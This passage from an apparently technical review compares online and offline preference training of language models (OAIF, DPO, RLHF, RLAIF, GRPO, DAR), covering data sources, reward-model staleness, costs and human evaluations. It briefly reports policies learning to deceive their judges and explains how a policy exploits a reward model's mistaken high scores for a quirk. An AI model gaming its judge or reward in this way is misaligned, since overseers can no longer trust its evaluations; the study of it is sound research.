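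Wang and colleagues then combined the two sources within a single response. The strong model wrote the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens, and the policy wrote the rest. These responses scored noticeably higher with the reward model, and most of their text was still typical of the policy. Policies trained on them did better than policies trained on either source alone. In a separate check, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the full response, which suggests that a good opening affects everything after it.

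*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also suggests that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning only, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

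A further test used fresh responses from the policy as the rejected responses in 10% of the data. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

These results seem to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that a dataset of excellent responses hardly helped, but the datasets were quite different. When both responses in a pair are excellent, DPO pushes down the probability of an excellent response. The 770-million-parameter policy may also have been too weak to learn from responses so unlike its own. But Tang and colleagues' pairs with a clearer contrast also failed, so these differences don't fully explain the conflict.

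Training on pairs of responses from a 72-billion-parameter model also partly teaches the policy to imitate that model. As discussed in the previous section, imitation can be a better use of a strong model than judging. When old responses do better in these studies, part of the advantage comes from imitation.

### Differences between tasks

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that the better source of responses depends on the task. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on either UltraFeedback's responses or the models' own, and labelled both sets with the same reward model. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses gave a higher win rate than training it on UltraFeedback's for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0 points), but a lower one for creative writing (2.9 points) and recommendations (3.3 points).

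They suggest that fresh responses help when answers are right or wrong, while open-ended tasks benefit from the variety that many models provide. This seems plausible, but AlpacaEval's 805 instructions cover many categories, so a 3-point difference within one category could easily be noise. Tang and colleagues also found large gains from fresh responses on summaries and helpfulness, which counts against a general rule because neither task has a single right answer.

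Across all tasks, the two sources were almost equal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.5 points from old responses and 2.9 from its own fresh responses. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain of 3.1 points from old responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but a gain of 9.5 from fresh ones. Both studies used the same prompts and benchmark and similar models, so their results conflict only on how much fresh responses help. The studies used different labelling models and training settings, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that their settings may not have been the best. These results alone don't show which of these differences mattered.

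Mixing the two sources equally worked better than using either alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 29.4% with the mix, against 27.9% and 27.3% with the single sources. The other model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, reached 20.6%, against 14.2% and 15.2%. Making the policy's own responses more varied, through higher sampling temperatures or prompts asking for a different answer, lowered both their quality and the final win rate.

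Li and Khashabi sampled the policy's responses only once, before training, as Wang and colleagues did in their main comparison. Sampling once removes the initial shift but not the gradual one, so neither study tests what OAIF adds by sampling again at every update.

### An online run that did worse

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared online and offline training when the policy had written all the responses. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and tested it on Danish tasks, with scores from an external reward model. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more.

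Zhang and colleagues think that online training made the policy exploit the reward model's biases, because each update responded to new scores on the policy's changing output, but they didn't measure this directly. A simpler explanation may be that the offline policy had better examples to learn from. The offline run chose from 64 responses per prompt, and the online run from only 16 to save computation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8. They call the result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

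According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. The quality of the fixed responses then limits what the policy can learn.

In OAIF, both responses come from the policy. At the first step, the average update equals a form of supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, because the average gradients for winners and losers are equal and opposite. But the winners change as the policy improves, so the theorem's fixed limit doesn't apply.

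*CROCO* also tested the initial shift by training EuroLLM-9B on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the result as a sharp contrast with training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses, but in multilingual training the average gain across seven languages was about 0.2 points with the smaller model's responses and 0.4 with EuroLLM-9B's own. The difference may also be due to the smaller model writing worse responses.

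### What the conditions have in common

Most of these results can be explained if training requires both responses better than the policy's usual ones and responses similar enough to its own for the update to change what it generates. A well-trained policy can produce both through sampling, but a weak one often can't, so it may be better to train a weak policy on a stronger model's responses first and switch to its own later. Zephyr's results support this order most clearly.

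For a small model, that probably means imitating or training offline on a stronger model's responses before starting OAIF. Guo and colleagues' SFT baseline had already learned from example answers, so their success doesn't show that OAIF would work as well from a weaker start. None of these studies used the same large, prompted judge to label both old and fresh pairs, so it is still unknown how much OAIF gains from freshness alone.

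### How old a response can be

The responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved online data slightly, performance at a given KL divergence stayed about the same, and it fell substantially only with more shuffling. Leaving out even a couple of batches could change the training curves considerably without necessarily making performance worse.

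Results from asynchronous training support the same conclusion. As described earlier, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained on responses that were one update old without losing quality. Lanchantin and colleagues tested semi-online DPO, in some runs waiting 100 updates between refreshes. Semi-online DPO performed about as well as fully online DPO on mathematics and instruction following, and both clearly beat offline DPO.

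Training in rounds makes the delay even longer. Sun and colleagues' Llama-3 policy gained 9.5 points from a first round on its own responses and another 10.5 from a second round on newly sampled ones. Refreshing the data once clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much more the policy would have gained from refreshing it at every step.

How outdated stored responses are depends on how far the policy has moved, which the number of updates measures only roughly. Tang and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times that of Guo and colleagues, so 100 updates could move the policy by very different amounts in the two set-ups. A more direct check is how likely the current policy is to produce the stored responses. Wang and colleagues used a score of this kind, averaged over tokens to reduce the effect of length. It was usually above 0.9 for a policy's own responses and below 0.6 for another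 model's. A developer could reuse a batch while the score stays high and sample again when it falls, although nobody in these studies tested a particular cut-off.

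## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF also trains the policy on its own current responses, so this can't explain an advantage of OAIF over RLHF. The methods differ in where the preferences come from, whether the policy learns from them directly or through a reward model, and the rule used to update the policy.

A developer can choose the update rule and the source of the scores separately, which gives four combinations:

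| Update rule | A reward model scores responses | A prompted judge scores responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | RLHF (human labels), RLAIF (AI labels) | Direct-RLAIF |
| Loss on preference pairs | Online DPO with a reward model | OAIF |

### How a reward model goes stale

During training, the policy's responses become less like the ones the reward model was trained on. The policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that get high scores by mistake.

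For example, suppose 0.01% of the starting policy's responses share a quirk. These responses are no better than the others, but the reward model scores them 2 points too high. With β = 0.2, the RLHF optimum multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the quirk appears in about 69% of the optimal policy's responses. The dataset of summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues used has 92,000 pairs. Only about 18 of its 184,000 responses would have the quirk, so a reward model trained on it would have little chance to learn the quirk's true value.

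New labels would soon correct the error, because the quirk is now common. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model during the run for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues describe a version with AI labels, iterative RLAIF, but consider it time-consuming. Guo and colleagues also think retraining the reward model alongside the policy would add a lot of complexity and cost.

A prompted judge can overrate the same quirk, but it is less likely to get worse as the policy changes, because it didn't learn from a small set of old pairs. Offline DPO also avoids staleness because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it uses the reward model only to label the dataset at the start, never to score responses from a policy that has since changed.

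### A judge against a reward model trained on its labels

To test the effect of the reward model, Guo and colleagues trained a third policy with online DPO, as in OAIF, but used RLAIF's reward model to label the responses. That reward model had learned from PaLM 2 Large's preferences. The third policy beat the RLAIF policy. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, it won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with PaLM 2 Large itself as the judge.

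If win rates combine as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the reward model was responsible for more than half of the gap between OAIF and RLAIF. OAIF won 82.4% of the time, a difference of 1.54 in log-odds. Replacing the reward model with the judge accounts for at least 0.85 of that, since the policy trained with the judge won more than 70% of the time. This leaves at most 0.69 for the change from reinforcement learning to DPO, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%.

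Guo and colleagues take the result as evidence of staleness. The reward model's imperfect copying of the judge could also explain it. Under Lee and colleagues' procedure, the reward model would have been built on PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, so it might have been worse than the judge from the first step.

Some indirect evidence favours the staleness explanation. Lee and colleagues' reward model for summaries, trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time. Guo and colleagues measured 73.2% for PaLM 2 Large itself. The reward model therefore seems to have been about as accurate as PaLM 2 Large on old pairs, and its weakness appeared only in training. The two figures come from different papers and perhaps different test pairs, so this is only suggestive. A direct test would measure how often the reward model and the judge agree on the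 policy's responses at the start, middle and end of a run.

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, while a reward model trained on such labels reached 66.4%, even though Lee and colleagues tested the labels on pairs that people found easier. Training on many noisy labels averages out some of the random errors, so using a weak judge to label each pair directly, without a reward model, may lose some accuracy.

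### Reinforcement learning without a reward model

Direct-RLAIF removes the reward model and keeps the reinforcement learning. The training program takes the judge's expected score for a response, rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, and uses it as the reward.

Linear rescaling converts the expected scores of the two earlier example responses, 7.4 and 6.85, into rewards of 0.42 and 0.30. Lee and colleagues trained with a value model, which predicts the reward, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. If the value model had predicted 0.35 for both responses, the first reward would be 0.07 above the prediction and the second 0.05 below it. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the update would make the first response more likely and the second less likely.

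Lee and colleagues compared direct-RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF, using PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller in both. Human raters preferred the summaries from direct-RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. The labeller was no larger than the reward model, so a difference in size can't explain the result.

The labels were different, though, because the reward model was trained on pairwise choices. PaLM 2 Extra-Small is very bad at those because of its strong position bias, so its scores for individual responses may have been better labels. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence for asking the judge directly, but neither isolates the effect of staleness.

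### PPO compared with DPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two algorithms on five preference datasets, using policies and reward models with 13 billion parameters. DPO trained directly on each dataset, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across a broad set of benchmarks. Its largest advantages were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

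The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT baseline.

The comparison also changed both the update rule and the data, because PPO trained on fresh responses and DPO on old ones. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to check computer code, has the same problem. It reports that GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points with 14 billion. The larger gap for the smaller model fits Tang and colleagues' finding that fresh responses matter more for small policies, but the results are little help in comparing the update rules.

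*Humanline* cites earlier work that separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the responses it trains on. PPO trained on a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO, while DPO trained on fresh responses closes much, but not all, of the gap with ordinary PPO. Most of PPO's lead therefore seems to come from the responses it trains on.

Guo and colleagues' results don't settle whether OAIF beats PPO. Their RLHF and RLAIF baselines followed Lee and colleagues' procedure, which uses REINFORCE. A well-tuned PPO baseline might have done better.

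### Why GRPO and online DPO give similar results

GRPO has no value model. The policy writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage A become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

With only two responses, this comes very close to online DPO. Suppose the judge's choice gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Leaving out the KL penalty, the first update then follows

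$$\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)}{|y_l|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Apart from the division by length, this is the direction of the DPO update. Later in training, DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the policy already orders correctly, while GRPO relies on a separate KL penalty to limit drift. But DPO's weights change slowly at β = 0.1, so the two rules should stay similar for quite a while.

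Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed slightly better than GRPO on mathematics and general instructions. A reward model scored the responses to general instructions, so the comparison tests the update rules rather than a prompted judge.

### Direct Advantage Regression

He and colleagues proposed an update rule that avoids both pairs and reinforcement learning. In direct advantage regression (DAR), the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the judge scores each one separately. The policy then trains on its own responses by supervised fine-tuning, with a weight on each response. The weight comes from an objective with two KL penalties, one for moving away from the reference model and one for moving away from the current policy π_t. With their main settings, it is

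$$w=\min\left(20,\;\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{0.1} e^{A/0.05}\right)$$

Here A is the response's score minus the average score for its prompt, rescaled across the batch. The first factor gives less weight to responses that are already much more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

The exponential is so steep that, if the first factor is 1, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap of 20, while one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. DAR is therefore close to plain imitation of the policy's own above-average responses.

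The table shows win rates against the SFT baseline, averaged over three seeds, for the training runs described earlier. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The best-of-4 method imitates only the highest-scoring response.

| Method | Labels | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human choices | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
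| Online DPO | Judge's choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | Judge's scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Judge's scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Imitating the best of 4 | Judge's scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | Judge's scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR came first on every task. Its fairer comparison is with RLOO, which used the same scores as DAR, because online DPO used a different kind of label. DAR led RLOO by 18 points on summaries but only 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness. Imitating the best of four responses did equally well on summaries, so DAR's weighting can't have produced the large gain there.

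In another experiment, He and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model and tested the policies on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. DAR scored 8.53 and RLOO 8.50, each with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so DAR's advantage depends on the set-up.

Online DPO's win rates may partly reflect its longer answers. On helpfulness, these averaged 654 characters, compared with 379 for RLOO and 362 for DAR.

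PPO probably performed poorly because it was not tuned well. He and colleagues searched over learning rates and penalties for unfinished answers, but only on the helpfulness task, and they suggest that a separate value model might have helped. They also report that the reinforcement learning methods needed three to five times fewer labels than the methods trained on pairs. This would save substantial money with an expensive judge, though the difference reflects the type of label as well as the update rule.

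### Rewards from comparisons within a group

GRPO needs a number for each response, but a pairwise judge gives only a winner. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a response's average win rate against the rest of its group:

$$r(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\big]$$

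In a group of eight responses, one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. If every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the responses are. The reward therefore ranks responses to one prompt but can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

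The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Each of the G responses is compared with the other G − 1, and counting each pair once gives G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. Eight responses need 28 comparisons, or 56 readings if each pair is read in both orders. Sixteen responses need 120 comparisons, or 240 readings. Scoring each response separately would take only 8 readings for the smaller group and 16 for the larger.

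Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with single scores on the same hardware, and so kept those experiments small. Even with single scores, they gave the judge as many GPUs as the policy, because their judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. (The policies also learned to deceive their judges, a problem for a later section.)

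With 56 readings, OAIF could instead label one pair from each of 28 prompts. Those labels carry up to 28 bits. If the judge is consistent, the 28 comparisons within a group of eight carry at most about 15 bits, because that is enough to specify any ranking of eight responses. By this measure, separate pairs use the judge more efficiently, although a group gives a finer ranking of each prompt's responses.

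Knockout tournaments take less compute than comparing every pair of answers. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) ran three tournaments among eight long answers, with seven comparisons in each, for a total of 21 instead of 28. Training took 68 hours instead of 89. The resulting policy also scored 6 points higher, which is surprising because the full set of comparisons contains more information. I don't expect that gain to hold everywhere. Scoring each answer separately took less compute but produced weaker policies.

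Responses scored one at a time often tie, which is one reason to use comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 graded responses on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

That paper (2026) reports identical scores for about two thirds of response pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it declared a tie on only 3.9%. In GRPO, tied responses get the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about which is better. Expected scores would break many of these ties.

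### Who supplies the preferences

RLHF and RLAIF can use the same reward model design and algorithm, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the labeller. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained each way. Human raters liked them about equally on summaries and helpfulness, and rated the RLAIF policy more harmless, even though reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, for example).

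AI labels are much cheaper individually, but OAIF uses many more of them. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 label prices, the costs on the summary task would be:

| Method | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, human labels on the fixed dataset | 92,000 | about $62,000 |
| RLAIF, AI labels on the fixed dataset | 92,000 | about $5,500 |
| OAIF, 2,000 steps | 256,000 | about $15,000 |
| OAIF, 12,000 steps | 1.5 million | about $92,000 |

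At these prices, OAIF becomes more expensive than human-labelled RLHF after about 8,000 steps. A developer can also reuse a fixed dataset for another policy, while OAIF needs new labels for each run. The estimates leave out the cost of hiring experts, and including it would favour the judge. Models as good as the GPT-4 of 2023 have also become much cheaper since then.

A judge applies the same instructions to every pair, whereas human labellers interpret theirs differently. This consistency helps only if the judge's standard is good. Human labels can also carry unwanted preferences. When Ivison and colleagues trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare chatbots, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes.

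In their experiments, datasets labelled by models generally gave better results than those labelled by people, but the datasets also differed in prompts, responses and size. The two most closely matched datasets come from the AlpacaFarm project, one with human labels and one with GPT-4's. Policies trained on them had average scores of 56.2 and 56.9 respectively, though the GPT-4 set was twice as large. Neither policy differed much from the SFT baseline.

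Even with a cheap and consistent judge, there is still the question of whose preferences the policy should learn. Guo and colleagues note that expectations vary between cultures and change over time, and see an advantage in being able to rewrite the judge's prompt. People can also inspect and criticize a written prompt. But the prompt leaves a lot unspecified, and there the judgments depend on what the judge's own developers trained into it. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy could amplify the judge's biases, and argue that in medicine, law and employment, labels from trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

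RLHF doesn't fully solve this problem either, since a few hired labellers or self-selected volunteers don't represent everyone the model will affect. But labellers can explain their choices, and a developer can decide whom to ask. With an AI judge, someone has to check separately that its preferences match those of the people affected.

There is little evidence that combining human and AI labels works better than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. When raters compared these two policies directly, they preferred the mixed-label policy 48% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

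This experiment tested one mixture on one task. Lee and colleagues suggest two alternatives that they didn't test: training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses, or using far more AI labels than human ones. The first seems more promising for OAIF because it would use the expensive human labels on responses that the policy generates.

### Memory and engineering

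The table estimates the memory each method needs for a policy with 2 billion parameters, a reward model and value model of the same size, and a judge with 70 billion parameters. It assumes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a model in training, and 2 bytes per parameter for a model that only reads or writes text. It excludes the working memory for the text itself.

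| Method | Models in use | Memory | Main engineering work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | 36 GB | Obtain a preference dataset |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | 72 GB | Collect labels, train the reward model, generate responses, keep the value model accurate |
| RLHF with GRPO | Policy, reference, reward | 40 GB | Collect labels, train the reward model, generate groups of responses |
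| Direct-RLAIF with a value model | Policy, reference, value, judge | 208 GB | Write a scoring prompt, generate responses, run the judge, keep the value model accurate |
| OAIF | Policy, reference, judge | 176 GB | Write a comparison prompt, generate responses, run the judge |

The judge takes up 140 GB of OAIF's total. If a commercial provider runs the judge, the developer needs only 36 GB, the same as for offline DPO.

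The value model is the hardest part of PPO to keep working. Ivison and colleagues generated responses in batches eight times as large, which cut training from 60 hours to 12 but made it very unstable, because the value model's predictions lagged behind the policy. They fixed this by recomputing the predictions for each small batch, and the average score then fell by only 0.6 points.

PPO spends most of its running time generating responses. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, this took more than 95% of PPO's three days, while offline DPO finished in nine hours. Online DPO also has to generate responses, so it loses most of offline DPO's speed advantage, but its update is still simpler than PPO's and has fewer settings to tune.

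## What human raters found

Most of the win rates so far came from language model judges, which may share the training judge's preferences. Guo and colleagues also had people rate the policies. Three raters saw several policies' responses to the same prompt. Each independently scored every response from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

Guo and colleagues showed raters the best online and offline checkpoints rather than the final policy from each training run. They chose these checkpoints partly by Gemini Pro's comparisons with the SFT baseline and partly by manual inspection. This kept offline DPO's late drop in quality from hurting its ratings, but choosing checkpoints by reading their outputs can unintentionally favour one method. The prompts also came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the ratings are a weak guide to how the policies would handle other requests.

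### Online against offline training

The raters preferred online training on all three tasks and with all three loss functions.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
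| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

The three online policies wrote summaries of almost the same quality, while the quality scores of the offline ones ranged from 2.93 to 3.46. IPO had the largest gap between its online and offline versions, mainly because the offline version did badly.

Offline DPO won a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons, far more than on the other tasks, although the gap in average quality was larger for helpfulness than for summaries. The SFT baseline scored 3.19 on helpfulness, so offline DPO improved on it by only 0.25 points and online DPO by 0.89.

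Guo and colleagues don't explain what counts as a tie. If three raters each pick the better of two responses, one response always gets at least two votes, so the ties must come from some other rule. Perhaps the raters could call a tie, or perhaps a win required all three votes. If a win required all three, 64% would be a stronger result than it looks, because many of the ties could be 2–1 votes for online DPO.

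### Estimating the number of comparisons

Guo and colleagues don't say how many items the raters compared, but the percentages suggest a number for summaries. The unrounded figures for ties and losses are 28.57% and 7.69%, which match 2/7 and 1/13. The smallest number of items that allows both is 91, with 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses, and 58/91 is indeed 63.74%.

The table gives counts inferred in the same way for the other comparisons. These counts were not reported, and any multiple of them would fit equally well. The last column gives the share of non-tied comparisons that online training won, with a 95% confidence interval.

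| Comparison | Smallest count that fits | Wins, ties, losses | Online's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 91 | 58, 26, 7 | 89% (79% to 95%) |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 99 | 58, 21, 20 | 74% (64% to 83%) |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 78 | 47, 28, 3 | 94% (84% to 98%) |
| Summaries, IPO | 54 | 35, 17, 2 | 95% (82% to 99%) |
| Summaries, SLiC | 63 | 45, 17, 1 | 98% (89% to 100%) |

The helpfulness count is the least certain. It fits the published percentages (58.60, 21.20 and 20.20) only if they were rounded to one decimal place. If they are accurate to two decimal places, the smallest count that fits is 401, and the interval narrows to 69% to 79%. For harmlessness and IPO, the percentage of losses is off by 0.01, as if someone had adjusted it to make the row add up to 100%.

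Even at the smallest sample sizes, every confidence interval lies well above 50%, so the preference for online training still holds. The results don't support ranking the loss functions, because the 7-point difference between SLiC's 71% win rate and DPO's 64% on summaries has a margin of error of about 15 points. The weaker result on helpfulness does seem to be real, though the evidence for it is only just strong enough if the count was 99.

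These intervals account only for the random choice of prompts the raters saw. Each row compares one online policy with one offline policy, and another training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

### Four policies at once

On summaries, the raters also compared four policies together. They preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, with ties in the other 26%. (The paper's introduction lists the SFT baseline among the four, but the figure with the results shows offline DPO instead.)

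The introduction gives the main result as 58.00%, and the other percentages are whole numbers, which suggests that raters judged 100 posts or a multiple of 100. With 100 posts, the 95% interval is 48% to 67% for online DPO and 3% to 14% for offline DPO. Online DPO's lead is therefore secure, but it may be the outright favourite half the time or less.

The other three policies would be only a few posts apart, so their order is uninformative. Counting first places also hides how good the runners-up were, since a policy whose summaries always came second would get 0%.

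### When the judge is no larger than the policy

The average quality scores for summaries, which allow a better comparison, were 3.95 for OAIF with the large judge, 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy, OAIF's score fell to 3.41.

They describe this as slightly better than RLHF and comparable to offline DPO. They don't report how much the scores varied, but if the standard deviation was about 0.8 points, the difference between two averages over 91 summaries would have a margin of error of about 0.23. The gaps of 0.03 and 0.05 would then be too small to distinguish from chance, while the large judge's lead of 0.49 over offline DPO would be well outside the margin.

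The human raters' scores, like Gemini Pro's win rates, suggest that OAIF's lead over offline DPO depended on having a much larger judge. This weakens the paper's main claim that online feedback is key.

Raters preferred a small policy trained on its own fresh responses, labeled by a much larger model, to one trained on old responses labeled by humans. This directly supports only a claim about the combined effect of changing both the responses and the source of the labels.

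The result with the small judge suggests that a developer with no access to a large model could roughly match offline DPO and RLHF on this task without buying preference labels from people.

### Human ratings of RLAIF and RLHF

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger human evaluation, with about 2,000 rating tasks. Each task had one prompt and several responses, and three people assessed it. For summaries and helpfulness, they ranked the responses without ties.

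The raters' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. With three raters, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between pairs of raters, so individual verdicts were quite noisy.

The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each comparison. The figure after the slash is corrected for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
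|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT baseline | 71% / 59% | 63% / 61% |
| RLHF against SFT baseline | 73% / 61% | 64% / 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% / 47% | 52% / 50% |
| RLAIF with an Extra-Small labeller against SFT baseline | 68% / 59% | not tested |
| Direct-RLAIF with an Extra-Small labeller against SFT baseline | 74% / 65% | 66% / no figure given |

People also preferred both RLAIF's and RLHF's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, about 80% of the time.

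Direct-RLAIF did at least as well against the SFT baseline with a much smaller labeller. On helpfulness, the labeller was the same model as the starting policy, so the policy improved without preferences from people or any other model.

For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues had people label each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. (OAIF's harmlessness comparison also had the most ties.) People judged 64% of the SFT baseline's responses harmless, 76% of RLHF's and 88% of RLAIF's. This is good evidence that labels from a model can train a safer policy than human labels can. But a refusal also counts as harmless, so the measure doesn't show whether the answers were useful.

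The labeller's size affected human ratings much less in RLAIF than in OAIF. Raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time with the large labeller and 68% with the Extra-Small one. This three-point difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappeared after the correction for length.

The reward model may explain the contrast with OAIF. It can reduce a weak labeller's errors, but it can also lose some of a strong labeller's accuracy. OAIF instead trains the policy directly on the labels.

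That p-value also implies a sample of roughly 1,500 judgements per comparison, but the percentages are rounded, so the number could be anywhere from 900 to 3,500. If Lee and colleagues counted each rater's verdict separately, there would be about a third as many different posts.

Results also varied between evaluations. A policy trained with the same labelling prompt as the main RLAIF policy beat the SFT baseline 67% of the time in the test of label quality, compared with 71% in the main evaluation. After the length correction, the label-quality result was the higher of the two, at 63% compared with 59%. Differences of a few points between evaluations therefore mean little.

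Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries themselves. The RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible details that weren't in the post, such as the author's age. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences or an invented closing question. But when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had produced each summary, the two policies' scores didn't differ significantly.

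The trained policies often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of a summary, and Lee and colleagues removed these before the raters evaluated the summaries.

### How much of the preference is for length

The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, and the SFT baseline's averaged 132. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses the ratio of two responses' lengths to predict which one people prefer, then used it to estimate the win rate for responses of equal length. For summaries, the correction more than halved the amount by which RLAIF's win rate exceeded 50%. It made little difference for helpfulness.

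On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully improved on the SFT baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

OAIF's responses were also significantly longer than those of the other methods. Guo and colleagues sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared the average quality scores. Online DPO scored higher than offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF on summaries of similar length, so length doesn't explain its whole advantage.

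The method is fairly rough, though. With 100 posts, each group would contain only about 17 summaries per policy. Summaries of the same length may also describe different posts, and a summary may be long because its post was complicated.

Guo and colleagues don't give a length-corrected win rate. Online DPO beat offline DPO on summaries 78% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A length correction of the same size in log-odds as the one for RLAIF's summaries would reduce this to about 68%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, depending on how much longer online DPO's summaries were. Guo and colleagues report no comparison at equal length for helpfulness or harmlessness.

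### Where people and models disagreed

When OAIF used the large judge, people and Gemini Pro rated its summaries similarly. Its win rate against offline DPO was 78% in human ratings (counting ties as half a win) and 82% in Gemini Pro's.

With the Extra-Small judge, Gemini Pro preferred OAIF's summary 36% of the time, whereas people scored the two policies almost equally. If quality scores and win rates were related in the same way as with the large judge, people's scores correspond to a win rate of about 47%. The margin of error assumed earlier gives a range of 33% to 61%. Gemini Pro's 36% is just inside that range, so chance could explain the disagreement.

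If the disagreement is real, random errors by Gemini Pro don't explain it. Gemini Pro agreed with human labels on only 69.3% of summary pairs, but random errors would pull a win rate towards 50%, not away from it. Gemini Pro would have to be penalising these summaries for something that people minded less.

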